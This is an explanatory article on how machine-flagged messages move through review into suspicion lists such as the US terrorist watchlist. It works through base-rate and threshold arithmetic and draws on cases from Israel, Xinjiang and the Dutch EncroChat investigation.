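# How machine-flagged messages become entries on suspicion lists

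## From message to entry: the stages and the arithmetic

Text classifiers are programs that estimate how strongly a piece of writing resembles a category, such as spam, harassment or threats of violence. Police forces, intelligence services, schools and AI companies use them to search more messages than staff could read. When a classifier flags a message and a person agrees that it looks dangerous, the writer's name may go to an investigating body and end up on a list of suspects. Being listed can lead to a police visit, extra airport checks or arrest.

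Several separate decisions lie between the message and the list. They usually come in this order:

| Stage | Who or what decides | What it leaves on file |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The writer | The text and the account it came from |
| Score | The classifier | A number expressing how strongly the text resembles the category |
| Threshold | Whoever configures the system, in advance | A setting that applies to every message |
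| Flag | Software, by comparing the score with the threshold | A yes-or-no mark |
| Alert | Routing software | An item in a reviewer's queue |
| Review | An analyst, police officer or company moderator | A confirmation or a dismissal |
| Referral | The organisation that confirmed the flag | A report to another organisation that can investigate |
| Entry | The organisation that keeps the list | A record naming a person as a suspect or as someone of interest |
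| Action | A police officer, border guard or airline screener | A note of the stop, search, refusal or arrest |

Not every pipeline has all nine stages. A police force that runs its own classifier needs no referral, and a company may close an account and take no further action.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company behind ChatGPT handles the middle stages. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, and trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context. A reviewer can find a violation, pass the case up for closer review, lower its priority or dismiss it. A smaller number of cases go on to an investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. According to OpenAI's *Helping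 people when they need it most*, the first human readers are a small team that can ban accounts. Most enforcement ends at that stage and involves only the company and the user, who can appeal.

Some records are made without a reviewer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can answer later messages more carefully. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and in its own tests they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They are not suspect records, but they show that a model's interpretation of a conversation can be kept after the conversation ends.

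The best-known example of the last two stages is the US terrorist watchlist, which covers people known or reasonably suspected to be involved in terrorism. A flagged message is only one of many kinds of evidence that can lead to a nomination. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* explains that analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI vet every nomination. The centre that maintains the list then checks whether the nomination meets minimum standards for identifying details and for evidence against the person. Each nomination goes through three or four reviews in all, according to The Cipher Brief's *How the Terrorist Watchlist Works*. The people who screen travellers see a name, a date of birth and other identifying information, but not the classified material available to reviewers.

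The people who act on a watchlist entry can be far removed from the original evidence. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes local police checking people against the list at routine traffic stops. If there is a possible match, the officer is instructed to call the FBI's Threat Screening Center. Airline screeners use subsets of the same list. The Congressional Research Service notes that screening can also turn up further information, which may then be added to the list.

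AI companies, schools, intelligence services and police forces run all or part of these pipelines. AI companies scan conversations with their chatbots. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no baseline for that figure (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Schools scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Intelligence services and police forces use AI for what *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) calls filtering, flagging and triage. Software sifts bulk data and marks items for an analyst to look at. The paper cautions that agencies keep most of these uses secret and that the public literature is mainly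 about the United States.

### What the score means

OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation models, which any software company can use to screen text, shows what a classifier typically returns. The model gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no mark in each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. OpenAI suggests using the overall flag for first-pass decisions and the scores for logs, audit trails and human-review queues. In one of the guide's examples, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. That score is reasonable because the category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, but it doesn't measure whether anybody means harm.

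There are two main ways to build such a classifier. In the older one, people collect thousands of messages and label each as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and developers train a fairly small model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the model is not given the policy itself. It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

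A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can take the policy as part of its input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, receives a policy and a message together and produces reasoning and a verdict. The organisation using it can change what the model checks for by editing the policy. Reviewers can also read the reasoning, but it is a less reliable explanation than it may appear. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in force.

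A model that reasons from a written policy is flexible, but it takes more time and computing power and does not guarantee better results. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. Large operators therefore have a reason to combine the two. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI has first run small, fast classifiers, set to catch as much as possible, and then passed what they caught to a slower reasoning model. A message flagged by such a pipeline may therefore have been flagged by two different kinds of model.

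A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if the classifier is calibrated. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, give the usual definition: of all the predictions a model makes with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be correct. Before producing each word or part of a word, a language model computes a number for every possible continuation. Software can convert the numbers for "threat" and "harmless" into probabilities, which serve as the model's confidence. If the provider hides those numbers, an operator can ask for the label many times and count how often each answer comes back.

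Probabilities obtained like this are often too high. Dhar and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in language models given a handful of labelled examples in the prompt. On a data set for detecting harmful prompts, with the examples picked at random, the gaps for three small models were 46.5 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 25.3 for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and 16.3 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B. Google's larger Gemini-2.5-flash, tested on other kinds of task, averaged 12.2. A correction step cut the gaps to 9.3 points in the worst of these cases and 4.5 for Gemini. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a broad evaluation from 2023 in which language models prompted to classify text were almost always miscalibrated and overconfident.

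Smaller trained models have the same problem. OpenAI's documentation once warned that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", a line quoted in a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. The current guide describes the score as the model's confidence and advises developers that rules based on it may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model. A flag doesn't imply a high score either, because someone chooses the threshold. In another post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports an image that failed moderation for violence at 0.35.

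### Ten million messages

Even a well-calibrated classifier runs into difficulty when the messages it is meant to detect are rare. If a service carries 10 million messages a day and 100 of them are real threats, the *base rate*, the share of all messages that truly belong to the category, is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Suppose the classifier flags 90 of the 100 threats and only one in a thousand harmless messages. Its *recall*, the share of real threats that it flags, is 90%, and its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless messages that it flags, is 0.1%. It therefore flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless messages, which brings the day's total to about 10,090 flags. *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 divided by 10,090, or about 0.9%.

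The false positive rate is calculated as a share of all harmless messages, while precision is calculated as a share of all flagged messages. They are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how often the classifier is wrong. On the same day's messages, the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, yet 99.1% of the messages it flags are harmless. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since the classifier is right about 99.9% of messages, and a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events such as attacks.

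With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Real threats | Threats flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Perfect recall | 100 | 100 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
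| Base rate ten times higher | 1,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | 8.3% |
| False positive rate ten times lower | 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Both of the last two changes | 1,000 | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Better recall catches ten more threats, which may matter a great deal, but it barely changes precision. A tenfold rise in the base rate and a tenfold fall in the false positive rate have almost exactly the same effect on precision. Even with both, slightly more than half the flags are wrong.

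The higher base rate is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the base rate in the third row of the table. For suicidal thoughts or intent, the estimate was 0.05%, and at that rate the same classifier would reach a precision of about 31%. The same software can therefore be tolerable for finding people in distress and very poor at finding people who plan an attack, because the base rates differ.

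The false positive rate in the example is, if anything, low. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that real computer intrusions are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber real detections unless a detector had a very low false alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in a hundred, with a rare exception near one in a thousand. Intrusion detection is a different task from reading messages, and classifiers have improved since. But at one in a hundred, the example would produce 100,000 false flags a day and a precision of 0.09%.

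*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) expresses the same relation using the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely a true item is to be flagged than a harmless one. For at least half of all flags to be right, the ratio must be at least (1 − *b*) / *b*, where *b* is the base rate. The paper examines tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest. At a base rate of 3%, those tools would need a ratio of about 32, but published evidence puts them between 2 and 6. The imaginary message classifier has a ratio of 900 but would need 99,999. With recall still at 90%, it could flag no more than nine harmless messages in a million.

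Better calibration cannot close the gap. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that preserves the order of scores leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. Rescaling can turn a misleading 0.9 into an accurate 0.01, which is useful to a reviewer, but the same messages remain above the corresponding threshold.

Calibrated scores also become misleading when threats are much rarer in use than in testing. Suppose developers tested a classifier on a collection in which half the messages were threats, and its scores were perfectly calibrated there. A score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one that a message was a threat. Since the collection started from even odds, that score multiplied the odds by nine. In the live stream the starting odds are 1 to 99,999, so multiplying them by nine gives a chance of about one in 11,000.

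Published test results need the same adjustment. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test set, measured by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. A classifier with precision and recall of 83% each on a test set where a third of the items are harmful would have a false positive rate of about 8.5%. It would flag 83 real threats and some 850,000 harmless messages among the 10 million.

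Requiring several warning signs at once reduces false alarms, but less than intuition suggests. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that monitors 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also had one real target and the system flagged that person too, each flagged resident would have a 1 in 227 chance of being the target. The calculation assumes that the indicators are independent.

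### What remains after the flag

The classifier is still useful to someone looking for threats by hand, because it sets aside 9,989,900 harmless messages and narrows the search from 10 million messages to 10,090. But if each flagged message has a different writer, about 111 innocent people are flagged for every guilty one, and at that threshold the classifier can distinguish among them only by their scores. When threats are rare, separating the guilty from the innocent among those who may face consequences therefore depends mostly on the steps that follow.

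Reviewers would have to discard all but 90 of the 10,000 false alerts, and keep all 90 true ones, for half the cases they hand over to be real. For nine in ten to be real, they could let through only ten false alerts.

Suppose instead, for illustration, that reviewers confirm 90% of the real threats and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless messages. They would pass on 81 real threats and 500 innocent people, so about 14% of confirmed cases would be real. That share is about fifteen times higher than among the flags alone, but it still means about six wrong names for every right one. Reviewers would also have dismissed nine real threats, in addition to the ten that the classifier never flagged.

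## What a flag shows and what an entry says

The calculations so far have counted messages, but each entry on a suspicion list is about a person. A message can resemble a threat without giving anyone a reason to suspect its writer, even if a reviewer agrees with the flag.

Suppose a classifier flags the message "I'm going to finish him tonight". To treat the account holder as a suspect, an investigator has to accept four premises:

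1. The software read the text correctly.
2. The writer meant it.
3. The account holder wrote it.
4. Messages of this kind are a ground for suspecting someone.

Before the classifier scores a message, other software may have transcribed it from audio, extracted it from a photograph or translated it from another language. That software can make mistakes, and the classifier receives only its output. The classifier can also misread slang in the original text, such as "finish him" in a chat between people playing a fighting game. Misreading also hides real threats. If a translation turns a threat into a greeting, the message gets a low score and nobody reads it.

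A text may not express an intention even when it is read correctly. People joke, quote song lyrics and write thrillers. Someone who reports a threat often has to repeat it word for word, so the victim's message can score as high as the offender's. Context usually makes the intention clear, but it may be in an earlier conversation or in a phone call that left no text.

It is hard to tell from the words alone who wrote a message. The account name identifies whoever registered the account, but families share tablets, pupils leave laptops open and thieves use stolen passwords. To find out who was typing, an investigator needs other evidence, such as login records or a witness.

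The last premise concerns the rule the classifier applies. Companies choose moderation categories to decide what may appear on their services. A category broad enough to include a war film can suit that purpose without being grounds for suspicion. More careful reading won't correct this, because the reviewer's job is to decide whether the message fits the category.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose the software classified nine in ten confirmed messages correctly, the writers were sincere in nine in ten of those, and the account holders wrote nine in ten of the rest. All three premises would then hold for 73% of the confirmed messages. No such percentage can show whether the category itself justifies suspicion.

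### From messages to people

People who write a lot have more chances to trigger a false flag. If the false positive rate is *f* and errors are independent, someone who sends *n* harmless messages has a 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance is 63% for someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages. A person who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day reaches 1,000 messages in 50 days.

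| Harmless messages sent | Chance of a false flag at a rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages may wrongly flag 63% of harmless people if each sends 1,000 messages. To keep that share of people at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless messages.

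Real errors are not independent, however. A classifier that misjudges a phrase once will usually misjudge it again, and people tend to reuse phrases. Hunters, crime novelists and emergency nurses write about weapons and wounds every week, so they may be flagged repeatedly. Speakers of a dialect can have the same problem. If the training data contain few examples of the dialect, the model applies patterns from the standard language, where the same words may be hostile. The people who labelled the data may also have mistaken the dialect's ordinary banter for abuse, and the model will then have learned the same mistake.

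The effect is easy to underestimate because it does not show up in the average error rate. For a hypothetical 1,000 innocent people who send 1,000 messages each, the table compares a classifier whose errors fall evenly on everyone with one whose errors fall mostly on 100 people who share a way of writing.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% for everyone | 0.91% for the 100, 0.01% for the other 900 |
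| False flags in total | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| People with at least one false flag | about 632 | about 186 |
| People with five or more | about 4 | about 95 |

When errors are concentrated in a small group, most people are spared, but waiting for several flags before acting becomes a much weaker safeguard. If errors were independent, an operator who acts only after five flags would wrongly single out about four people. With concentrated errors, the same rule wrongly singles out about 95, nearly all of them from that small group. A person's five flags may all come from one turn of phrase, so they aren't necessarily five separate pieces of evidence.

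### What a watchlist entry requires

The written test for adding someone to the US terrorist watchlist is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is a known or suspected terrorist (Congressional Research Service, 2023). It requires an individualised judgement that the agency can put into words, based on the totality of the circumstances and reasonable inferences from them, but it sets no minimum probability.

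A score alone fits this test badly. It is hardly individualised, since anyone else who sent the same words in the same context would normally have received the same score. It also doesn't state a fact about what the person has done. The message the classifier finds is the most useful thing it supplies, because the message may fit the test better. If a reviewer reads that the writer has bought a particular weapon and chosen a date, the agency can cite and check those details.

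The score can still count as one circumstance among several, and its weight depends on what investigators already knew. The classifier in the earlier example is 900 times as likely to flag a real threat as a harmless message, yet a flagged message from the general stream had only a 0.9% chance of being a real threat. If two pupils had warned their school about a classmate, and their warning gave a particular message a 1% chance of being a real threat before it was flagged, a flag would raise that chance to about 90%.

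The calculation works only if the school chose that message before running the classifier. If it searches 1,000 of the classmate's messages and finds a flag, it has learned very little, because an innocent pupil has a 63% chance of producing the same result. Even if every real attacker triggered at least one flag, that result would be only 1.6 times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent pupil, so a suspicion of 1% would rise to about 1.6%.

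The watchlist also has a rule about protected speech. Coin Center, a US policy group, summarises what the FBI has published in its commentary *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*. Only agencies can nominate people, and they may not do so solely because of someone's race, ethnicity or religion, or because of beliefs and activities that the First Amendment protects. Since the rule covers only nominations made solely on these grounds, protected speech can still count alongside other evidence. This matters for text classifiers, which work mainly on speech, because a furious but lawful post about a politician may share most of its vocabulary with a real threat.

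Reason reported in July 2026 that documents showed the FBI seeking AI tools to flag Americans before they act. According to Coin Center, the interest came from the Threat Screening Center, the part of the FBI that manages the watchlist. The FBI could seek such tools without using them to nominate people, and a nomination based on a prediction would still have to meet the written test.

GAO describes a subset of the watchlist for people who fall short of reasonable suspicion but have connections to known or suspected terrorists. US citizens in this subset may lose travel benefits such as low-risk airport screening, and permanent residents may face closer immigration checks. These entries record an association, so a person's presence in the watchlist data does not always mean that an agency had reasonable suspicion about that person.

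### A greeting translated as a threat

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had captioned a Facebook photo "good morning" in Arabic. The photo showed him leaning against a bulldozer in Beitar Ilit, the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked. The Independent reported that Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to Gizmodo, police released him after several hours.

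Police confirmed only part of this story. A spokeswoman acknowledged that the man was arrested on suspicion of incitement and released (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). The other details come from the newspaper Haaretz, and police would neither confirm nor deny them (Arab News, 2017, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*). The most damaging of these details, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, is that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

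If Haaretz was right, the mistake was in reading the text. There was no dispute about who had written the post, and a real call to attack people would have been a matter for the police. The photograph of the man with a bulldozer seems to have made the error more convincing. The New Arab's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian after Facebook translates 'Good morning' to 'Attack them'* reports that the post allegedly alarmed police because of recent vehicle-ramming attacks. But a construction worker may well pose with a bulldozer whatever the caption, so the picture supported the threatening interpretation mainly for someone who already believed the translation.

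An officer who knew Arabic could have caught the mistake in seconds. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's transliteration was not a real Arabic word, although it could look like the verb "to hurt". The error came from translation software rather than a threat classifier, but a classifier working on the translation would have correctly given the mistranslated words a high score.

### Lawful behaviour as an indicator in Xinjiang

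In China's Xinjiang region, a flag could be based on accurate facts and still give no grounds for suspicion. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, took it apart to find out how it worked. The researchers did not log in or connect to the platform's servers, so they learned much more about the app than about the central system.

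Much of the system appeared to consist of simple if-then rules. For instance, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, an official had to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not tell to what extent the central system also used more complex algorithms. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had stopped using smartphones, seldom used their front door, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's internet traffic.

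An alert on the app was an order to investigate. When a household used an unusual amount of electricity, an official had to find out why and choose a reason from a menu that included new appliances, renovation and farm work. Another option marked the person as suspicious because there was "no explanation". The official then decided whether the police should investigate further.

Only some of the inputs were communications, and fewer still were the contents of communications:

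| Kind of input | Examples from the app or the leaked list |
|---|---|
| Content | "Violent terrorism" recordings and suspicious web addresses on a phone; downloading or sharing forbidden recordings |
| Records of contact | Calls from a foreign number, with their dates and lengths; links to people abroad |
| Communication tools | Use of WhatsApp, Viber or a virtual private network |
| Other behaviour and circumstances | Electricity use, petrol purchases, travel, religious practice, number of children, relatives |

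Human Rights Watch did not find a classifier that scored the wording of private messages. It also could not establish how the platform identified phones with forbidden content. Officers may have found that content by searching the phones by hand. The Xinjiang case therefore provides evidence about how a state can turn a flag into suspicion, but little about how accurate text classifiers are.

A leaked spreadsheet shows that these flags could lead to detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses the spreadsheet, known as the Aksu List, which names over 2,000 people whom officials sent to "political education" camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. An anonymous source gave the list to Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as immediate family, and two outside experts judged the list authentic. Human Rights Watch did not publish the whole list, to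 protect the source, but The Jakarta Post's *Big data 'turbocharged' repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020) reports that the news agency AFP saw parts of it.

The list gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason for detaining a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry recorded their length to the second. Researchers called the number and reached her sister. The error was treating calls from abroad as suspicious. Better data would not have corrected it, because nobody had mistranslated a message or confused one caller with another.

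Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list, or just over 200, but accused none of them of committing, inciting, supporting or plotting violence. About one in five, or roughly 40 people, had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The others were relatives of someone who had done so or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The list does not describe the material, so nobody can tell from it whether any of the 40 had shared something dangerous.

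According to another entry, officials sent a man to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". The US watchlist test requires an agency to have grounds for suspicion before it makes an entry, but here the authorities started with suspicion, and the man would remain a suspect until they could rule it out.

Officials assessed the people the platform flagged. One of them told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that, at first, police and village committees detained anyone an evaluator marked as suspicious. The official said arrest quotas led officials to take people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, evaluators rarely marked anyone and asked leading questions that produced harmless answers, partly because they had too many checks to do properly. This is one person's account, and the Aksu List cannot confirm it because it covers only detainees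 and does not show how many flagged people officials cleared.

Chinese officials reject the accusations. According to DW's *Uighur detentions 'turbocharged' by technology* (2020), they describe the camps as vocational training centres that help to prevent terrorism and improve employment, and say that everyone who attended has "graduated" and gone home. The Aksu and Xinjiang authorities did not immediately answer AFP's questions about the list, and the companies that developed the platform and the app did not answer a letter from Human Rights Watch. CNN's *Chinese police use app to target 'suspicious' citizens in Xinjiang* quotes earlier statements in which Chinese authorities accused Human Rights Watch of persistently making false allegations about China. In 2022, the regional government dismissed a critical UN assessment as the product of false information and rumours, according to China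 Daily's *Xinjiang hits back over UN assessment*. In these replies, officials do not explain why a sister's phone calls should count as a reason for detention.

### When a flag is only a lead

Defenders of automated flagging can reply that a flag is only a lead. Investigations have always started from weak information, and police look into an anonymous call about a bomb even if most such calls are false. On this view, a flag needs to be right only often enough to justify the next check. In the earlier example, a company would make about 111 fruitless checks for each real threat. That may be reasonable if a check means that a moderator reads a few more lines of a conversation, but it is much harder to defend if a check means sending armed police to someone's door.

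The reply is sound when the flag has no serious consequences of its own and the next check can clear the person. That check also has to draw on something other than the flag, such as the original wording or evidence of who was using the account. According to Haaretz, the Israeli police arrested the worker before anyone had made the obvious check, so they treated the translation as sufficient evidence. In Xinjiang, an alert could bring an official to someone's home to ask about relatives and search a phone, and that visit was itself a burden.

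Whether a flag remains a lead also depends on how people record it. If a file states that software flagged one post and that nobody who knows Arabic has read it, the next officer knows how weak the evidence is and what to do about it. But if the file states only that the man is suspected of incitement, the officer cannot tell that the suspicion rests on a translation.

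## Thresholds set by workload

Before a classifier runs, someone has to decide how high a message must score for the software to flag it. That person can base the threshold on the harm that mistakes do or on the number of alerts the staff can read. Sometimes a superior expects a certain number of names, and the person has to set the threshold low enough to produce them.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

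The standard method in decision theory compares costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a real threat, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss. Ignoring the message costs *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub> on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

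If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The calculation uses only how much worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Flag when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 91% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
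| 999 times as much | 0.1% |

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next, so an organisation that follows this method needs a separate cut-off for each step. A 0.1% chance that a flag is correct can be enough to justify a second reading of the message, but even a 10% chance may not justify a police visit.

The formula can also show how an operator's existing threshold weighs misses against false alarms. In the earlier example of 10 million messages, 0.9% of flags were real threats. Flagging all those messages is better than flagging nothing only if a miss does at least 111 times as much harm as a false alarm. An operator who flags them is acting as if the ratio were that high, even if they have never discussed it.

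The method is hard to apply in practice because it needs accurate probabilities at the very bottom of the scale, where a classifier has to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and many classifiers are overconfident. Another difficulty is that an agency takes the blame for an attack it missed, while an innocent writer suffers most of the harm from a false alarm. If the agency considers only the consequences for itself, it will set the cut-off too low.

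### Filling the reviewers' day

Many organisations have a more immediate problem, which is that their reviewers can read only so many alerts. Under a capacity rule, the operator chooses the threshold *t* so that the expected number of messages scoring above *t* equals *K*, the number of alerts reviewers can handle. With *N* messages a day, that means

*N* × (share of messages scoring above *t*) = *K*

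The operator can set *t* in advance from past traffic, or software can sort the messages by score and reviewers can work down from the top until their shift ends. Neither method needs calibrated probabilities, because only the order of the scores matters.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the classifier from the earlier example sorts an ordinary day's 10 million messages, including 100 real threats, as follows. The scores are not probabilities.

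| Threshold | Messages above it | Real threats among them | Precision | Share of real threats among messages added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 60 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 5,000 | 83 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.70 | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

With any classifier that ranks messages reasonably well, precision falls as the queue gets longer, because lowering the threshold adds messages that are less likely to be threats than those already in the queue.

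Suppose each reviewer can read 100 alerts a day. In the next table, the traffic and the number of staff vary, but the mix of messages stays the same.

| Situation | Messages | Alerts reviewers can read | Threshold | Real threats flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 10 reviewers | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.90 | 70 of 100 | 7% |
| Quiet day, 10 reviewers | 2 million | 1,000 | 0.80 | about 17 of 20 | 1.7% |
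| Busy day, 10 reviewers | 20 million | 1,000 | 0.95 | 120 of 200 | 12% |
| Ordinary day, 50 reviewers | 10 million | 5,000 | 0.80 | 83 of 100 | 1.7% |

On the quiet day, the software flags a message that scores 0.85, but on the other two days it would not flag the same message unless the organisation hired more reviewers. Whether someone comes under review therefore depends partly on how much other people wrote that day. The rule would send 1,000 messages to reviewers even on a day with no real threats.

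Precision is highest on the busy day, even though the software misses 80 real threats. A manager who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the team performed best on the day it was most overloaded.

Expanding the team from 10 reviewers to 50 adds 13 real threats and 3,987 harmless messages to the queue. Suppose, as before, that reviewers confirm 90% of the real threats and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless messages. Ten reviewers would pass on 63 real threats and about 47 messages from innocent people, while fifty would pass on 75 real threats and about 246 messages from innocent people. The share of confirmed cases that are real would fall from 58% to 23%.

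Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, reviewers should stop at roughly 0.90, because only about 0.3% of the messages between 0.80 and 0.90 are real threats. With a single reviewer, the capacity rule sets the threshold too high, at 0.99, and nobody reads the messages just below it, 5% of which are real threats.

An organisation can combine the rules by using costs to set the lowest score worth reading and capacity to decide how far down reviewers get on a given day. On a quiet day, reviewers would finish early or spend longer on each alert. Even if their time is already paid for, having them read below the lowest score adds risk, because every additional harmless message brings another chance of a wrong confirmation.

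### The case for ranking

When reviewers can't read every flag, ranking by score is still the best way to find as many real threats as possible. Suppose they have 10,090 flags and time to read 1,000. They will see about nine real threats if they read in order of arrival, but 70 if they start with the highest scores. As long as likelier threats get higher scores, no other set of 1,000 would contain more real threats on average, because any swap would replace a likelier threat with a less likely one.

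In this example, treating every flag alike would leave 61 more real threats unread each day, though it may seem fairer. It would not help innocent writers as a group either, since the reviewers would read 991 harmless messages instead of 930.

Ranking by likelihood alone can still put alerts in the wrong order when some threats are much worse than others. A 2% chance of a planned murder may deserve attention before a 30% chance of a fist fight. The natural correction is to rank by probability multiplied by harm. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, written for developers who have to deal with child sexual abuse material, describes a Google tool that gives images and videos a higher review priority the more likely they are to show abuse. It also recommends human review of signals that are high in confidence or in severity.

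A ranked queue also conceals its own failures. Reviewers never see the threats that fall below the line, unless someone samples messages from there.

### Murder plots on EncroChat

In the spring of 2020, Dutch police had too many intercepted messages and too little time to read them. A message about a killing planned for that night was of little use if police read it a week later. The messages came from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that organised crime groups used for drug dealing, money laundering and plots to kill rivals. French investigators had put a software implant on an EncroChat server, and from 1 April they collected live messages and shared them with the Dutch. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* puts the total at 25 million messages or more, while Security Management's *NFI model filtert doodsbedreigingen uit criminele chats*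 puts it at about 20 million.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, had a classifier ready when the messages started to arrive. The classifier began in late 2019 as research software for spotting talk about drugs. The developers first trained a neural network on web pages and newspaper articles, so it could handle ordinary language, and then on the messages of suspected criminals.

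To adapt the model to threats, the developers compiled a list of signal words that might point to a planned murder or kidnapping, such as "sleep", "dolls" and "disappear". Europol, the EU's police agency, helped with similar lists in French and English. Police officers labelled sentences containing these words as threatening or non-threatening, because most uses of a word like "sleep" are harmless. The developers then trained the model on tens of thousands of the labelled sentences. According to Computer Weekly, the model took a few weeks to learn how the suspects communicated and several more to distinguish threats from other messages.

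*Threat To Life model*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes software that gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and compares it to a search engine. Police decide whether to warn or protect anyone. The entry gives April 2020 as the start of the model's use and still listed it as in use in December 2025. It acknowledges that the model can miss threats and raise false alarms, but it gives no error rates or threshold, and the field for an impact assessment is empty.

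By July 2020, Dutch investigators had warned 22 people that criminal gangs might attack them. EuroPython's *Threat to Life* (2023), the summary of a conference talk by a data scientist at the Nederlands Forensisch Instituut, says the model had led to warnings and protection for dozens of potential victims. The institute's report, *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2023), says the model helped prevent assaults, kidnappings and killings.

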